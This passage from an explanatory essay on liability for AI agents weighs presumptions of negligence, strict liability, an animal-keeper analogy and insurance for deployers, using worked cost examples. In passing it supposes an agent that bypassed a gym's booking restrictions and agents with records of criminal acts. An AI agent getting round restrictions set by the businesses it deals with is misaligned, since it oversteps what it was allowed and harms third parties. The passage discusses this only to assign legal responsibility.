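If proving care would cost a deployer $4,000, it may pay $2,500 to settle a claim it would win. Hay and Spier point out that a claimant who expects this may sue whether or not the claim has merit. This is the best argument against presumptions for small losses, where the cost of a defence can easily exceed the amount in dispute.

American defendants already face this risk without a presumption, because demands for documents are expensive to meet. The claimant would also have to prove the basic fact, which excludes people who cannot link their loss to the deployer's agent. A legislature could reduce the risk further by making claimants pay the deployer's legal costs if they continue the case after receiving a log that clearly shows reasonable care.

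In *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000) argue that a strong presumption for defendants prevents lawsuits but encourages carelessness, while a strong one for claimants does the reverse. However, Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work in which a slight shift in favour of defendants can increase litigation. This could happen if defendants took less care and caused more accidents.

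A presumption also works somewhat like a tax on using agents, because even careful deployers will sometimes fail to prove that they took care. In the worked example, a careful deployer's expected damages rise from $100 to $300 a year. Some small firms would decide their agents were no longer worth running.

That is not always a bad result. The precaution costs $2,000, and the agent still causes an average of $1,000 of harm with it in place, for a total of $3,000. Under the presumption, the deployer pays only $2,300 of this. If a firm gives up its agent because it gains less than $2,300 from it, the agent was also worth less to the firm than the $3,000 it cost the firm and its victims together.

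The presumption would deter too much deployment if record-keeping, legal fees and weak claims added more than $700 a year to the deployer's costs. Added costs that high are more likely for a sole trader than for a company spreading the cost of one logging system over hundreds of agents. The presumption would also deter too much deployment if society gained from agents in ways deployers could not charge for, such as improvements that developers make after seeing how people use the agents.

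### Evidence from earlier changes in the burden of proof

No general presumption against deployers of AI agents has been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effects. Guerra and colleagues call the effect of presumptions on care "ultimately an empirical question" even for ordinary accidents, and they offer their model for others to test.

Traffic law would be a good place to study the effects of rebuttable liability presumptions. Since 1909, German drivers who injure someone have had to prove that they were not at fault. Italian law presumes that both drivers in a collision were equally to blame, but if only one proves that he or she drove carefully, the other bears the whole loss.

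Guerra and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that such rules have led European drivers to install dashcams. Almost all European insurers encourage this with discounts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the presumption. Drivers who install cameras also don't necessarily drive more safely. For AI agents, this evidence suggests at most that deployers might keep better logs if they had to prove they took care. Better logs would still help courts distinguish careful deployers from careless ones.

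Research on juries gives another reason to be cautious about predicted values of q and r. In some American states, victims who are more than half to blame receive nothing, while in others they receive a reduced amount. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% in states where this would end the claim. The paper itself tests whether mock jurors make similar adjustments in AI cases. Jurors who thought a presumption unfair to a careful deployer might likewise accept weak evidence of care.

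### Whether negligence law is enough

Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's AI agents resemble ordinary products and don't need a new legal system. Developers should usually bear the loss because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. Users should be liable to the extent that they understand the risks. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate should not be able to blame the developer alone.

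Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), does propose changes. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law imposes strict liability. He would also adapt a rule from medical malpractice for cases where nobody can tell whether better care would have prevented the harm. Under this rule, the court multiplies the loss by the probability that the defendant caused it. If a confirmation step had a 40% chance of preventing a $100,000 loss, the victim would receive $40,000 instead of nothing.

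He also concedes that without presumptions "or comparable tools", victims bear the loss and companies have less reason to prevent it. His position is therefore compatible with a presumption, as long as the presumption adjusts negligence law rather than replacing it.

Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, but he expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Axios notes that negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging. In the formula, unclear norms bring q and r closer together, because courts have trouble telling careless deployers from careful ones. A presumption cannot fix this, because a deployer needs to know what it must prove to rebut it.

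If courts inferred fault from the circumstances, as Anat Lior suggests, q would rise without any new statute. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," she told Axios. Such an inference should work better for her example of a car running a red light than for acts that might have been proper, such as selling shares.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for dangerous AI. Such a rule would also avoid the question of whether software can commit a tort, if the statute made the developer or deployer directly liable for the harm.

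Strict liability also affects how much people use something dangerous. A careful deployer that never has to pay under a negligence rule has no financial reason to consider the harm its agents still cause. In the worked example, a firm running 1,000 careful agents would cause $1 million of harm a year on average. Under strict liability, it would pay for all of that harm, so it would run only the agents that were worth the cost.

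Gómez concludes that a presumption makes sense if accidents are much more common among careless people, because an accident is then good evidence of carelessness. Strict liability, in Gómez's view, suits activities where serious harm remains likely despite good care. In the worked example, carelessness makes harm six times as likely, which favours a presumption. The risk from an agent built to find and exploit security flaws may stay high however carefully people supervise it, in which case strict liability would be more suitable.

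*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a historical argument for strict liability. American courts adopted it for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, partly because injured people struggled to prove that manufacturers had been negligent. The rule has since drifted back towards negligence for design defects and inadequate warnings. A strict rule for AI could drift in the same way unless a statute set it out clearly.

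Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence is genuinely unavailable, but does not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. This distinction favours a presumption against companies that could have kept records. They keep their defence only if they record what their agents do.

A liability rule can also combine fault with strict liability. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes that a negligent operator should pay for harm caused by a robot's decisions, and that the manufacturer should pay if neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, even if the robot had no defect. Courts can judge whether an operator ignored a warning, but they have little idea how much a manufacturer should have spent on safety research, so the proposed rule leaves that decision to the manufacturer and makes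 it bear the remaining losses.

In the worked example, those losses average $1,000 a year for each careful deployer. If a supplier with 10,000 such customers could halve the remaining risk, it would save $5 million a year, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on safety. It could also charge customers by how much they used their agents, so that heavy users paid for the extra risk.

The rule gives the manufacturer a reason to prove the operator's negligence, because doing so lets it avoid paying. Guerra and colleagues therefore expect manufacturers to build recording equipment into their robots. Under this rule, the developer, rather than the removed gym customer, would have to prove that Andrew was careless, and so would have a reason to keep the necessary records.

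But the model assumes that the operator has some control over the robot, and it excludes fully autonomous machines. It also assumes that the manufacturer charges for its product. A volunteer project that gives away agent software has no sales revenue to pay damages with.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses standard accident economics to argue that if several parties can each reduce a risk, putting all the liability on one leads the others to spend too little on prevention. It notes that at present, a person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not. A presumption against deployers should therefore let them recover money from suppliers.

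### Agents as dangerous animals

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, looks to Britain's Animals Act 1971 for a way to make users liable. Under the Act, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the damage it does, however good the cage was. For other animals, such as dogs, the keeper is generally strictly liable only if they knew of the animal's dangerous characteristics.

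Krook combines these rules into one for AI. The user would be the agent's keeper and strictly liable if they knew the agent was dangerous, for instance because it lacked safeguards or had a record of criminal acts. If Andrew knew his agent had already bypassed the gym's booking restrictions, he would resemble the owner of a dog that had bitten someone before.

Krook recognises that the main weakness of this rule is that, if agents misbehave rarely and at random, a user may have no warning before the first serious incident. The rule would then excuse the user just as a negligence rule would, and the victim would still have to prove what the user knew. A legislature could avoid this by listing types of agent whose keepers are liable regardless of what they knew, as keepers of tigers are. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, and a software update could make a safe agent dangerous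 overnight.

The comparison also leaves out the developer. Unlike a tiger's breeder, an AI company can often change the agent's behaviour after selling it. Treating the user as the only keeper would excuse the company best able to make the agent safer.

### What insurers charge and what they exclude

Insurance changes a deployer's calculation because the insurer pays the damages. A fair premium in the worked example, excluding the insurer's own costs and profit, would be as follows.

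| | Careful deployer | Careless deployer | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | $100 | $1,800 | $1,700 |
| Presumption | $300 | $4,800 | $4,500 |

An insurer that can check whether a deployer took the precaution can charge careful deployers less. With a presumption, the discount is $4,500, which more than covers the precaution's $2,000 cost, but without one the discount is too small to cover it. If the insurer cannot check, it has to charge everyone the same, and the deployer gains nothing by being careful. A presumption would therefore give insurers a reason to require logs, confirmation steps and limits on permissions before covering an agent.

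Many losses involving AI fall under older policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that an insurer with many such policies cannot see how much AI risk it has taken on or learn from the claims. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, responded with optional wording that has let insurers exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and by mid-2026 regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

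Other insurers sell AI-specific cover. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Munich Re emphasises models that perform badly or get worse over time, while Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market emphasise false output and wider AI liability. Apollo ibott covers liability for autonomous systems. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the exclusions to create "repurchase demand", as companies buy back protection their general policies no longer provide.

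If a presumption were enacted during this change, a small firm might discover after an accident that it was presumed to be at fault and that its general policy no longer covered AI. If it then went bankrupt, the victim would gain little from the presumption. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving firms time to buy cover before the rule took effect.

### The case for compulsory cover

The user with $20,000 has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Staying careless and uninsured costs that user an average of $960 a year under the presumption, while taking the precaution and paying a fair premium costs $2,300. If the law required cover for the full loss, the user would pay $2,300 in total with the precaution and $4,800 without it, and so would take the precaution. The victim could also collect the full amount. New York requires car owners to carry insurance for much the same reasons.

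Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can check that users take precautions and authorities can find uninsured users. Cars have number plates and registered owners, but anyone can run an agent on a home computer without telling anybody. It would be easier to require companies that supply agents or run them commercially to buy insurance, and to let household users rely on the supplier's policy. This would still leave users of free software without cover.

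Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 careful deployers under the presumption and charges each $300 a year, for a total of $3 million. In an ordinary year, about 100 of their agents cause harm, and the insurer pays for about 30 of them, which uses up the $3 million. If a faulty update made all 10,000 agents cause harm in the same week, and courts still held 30% of the deployers liable, the insurer would owe $300 million.

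Insurers protect themselves from such events with exclusions and limits on each claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that, as a result, the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It describes compulsory insurance for those risks as the largest possible change from the present, "for better or worse". Insurers could much more easily price compulsory insurance for ordinary losses with a fixed limit, as in car insurance. This would help people like PocketOS's customers, but would pay for only a small part of the damage from a failure that affected thousands of agents at once.
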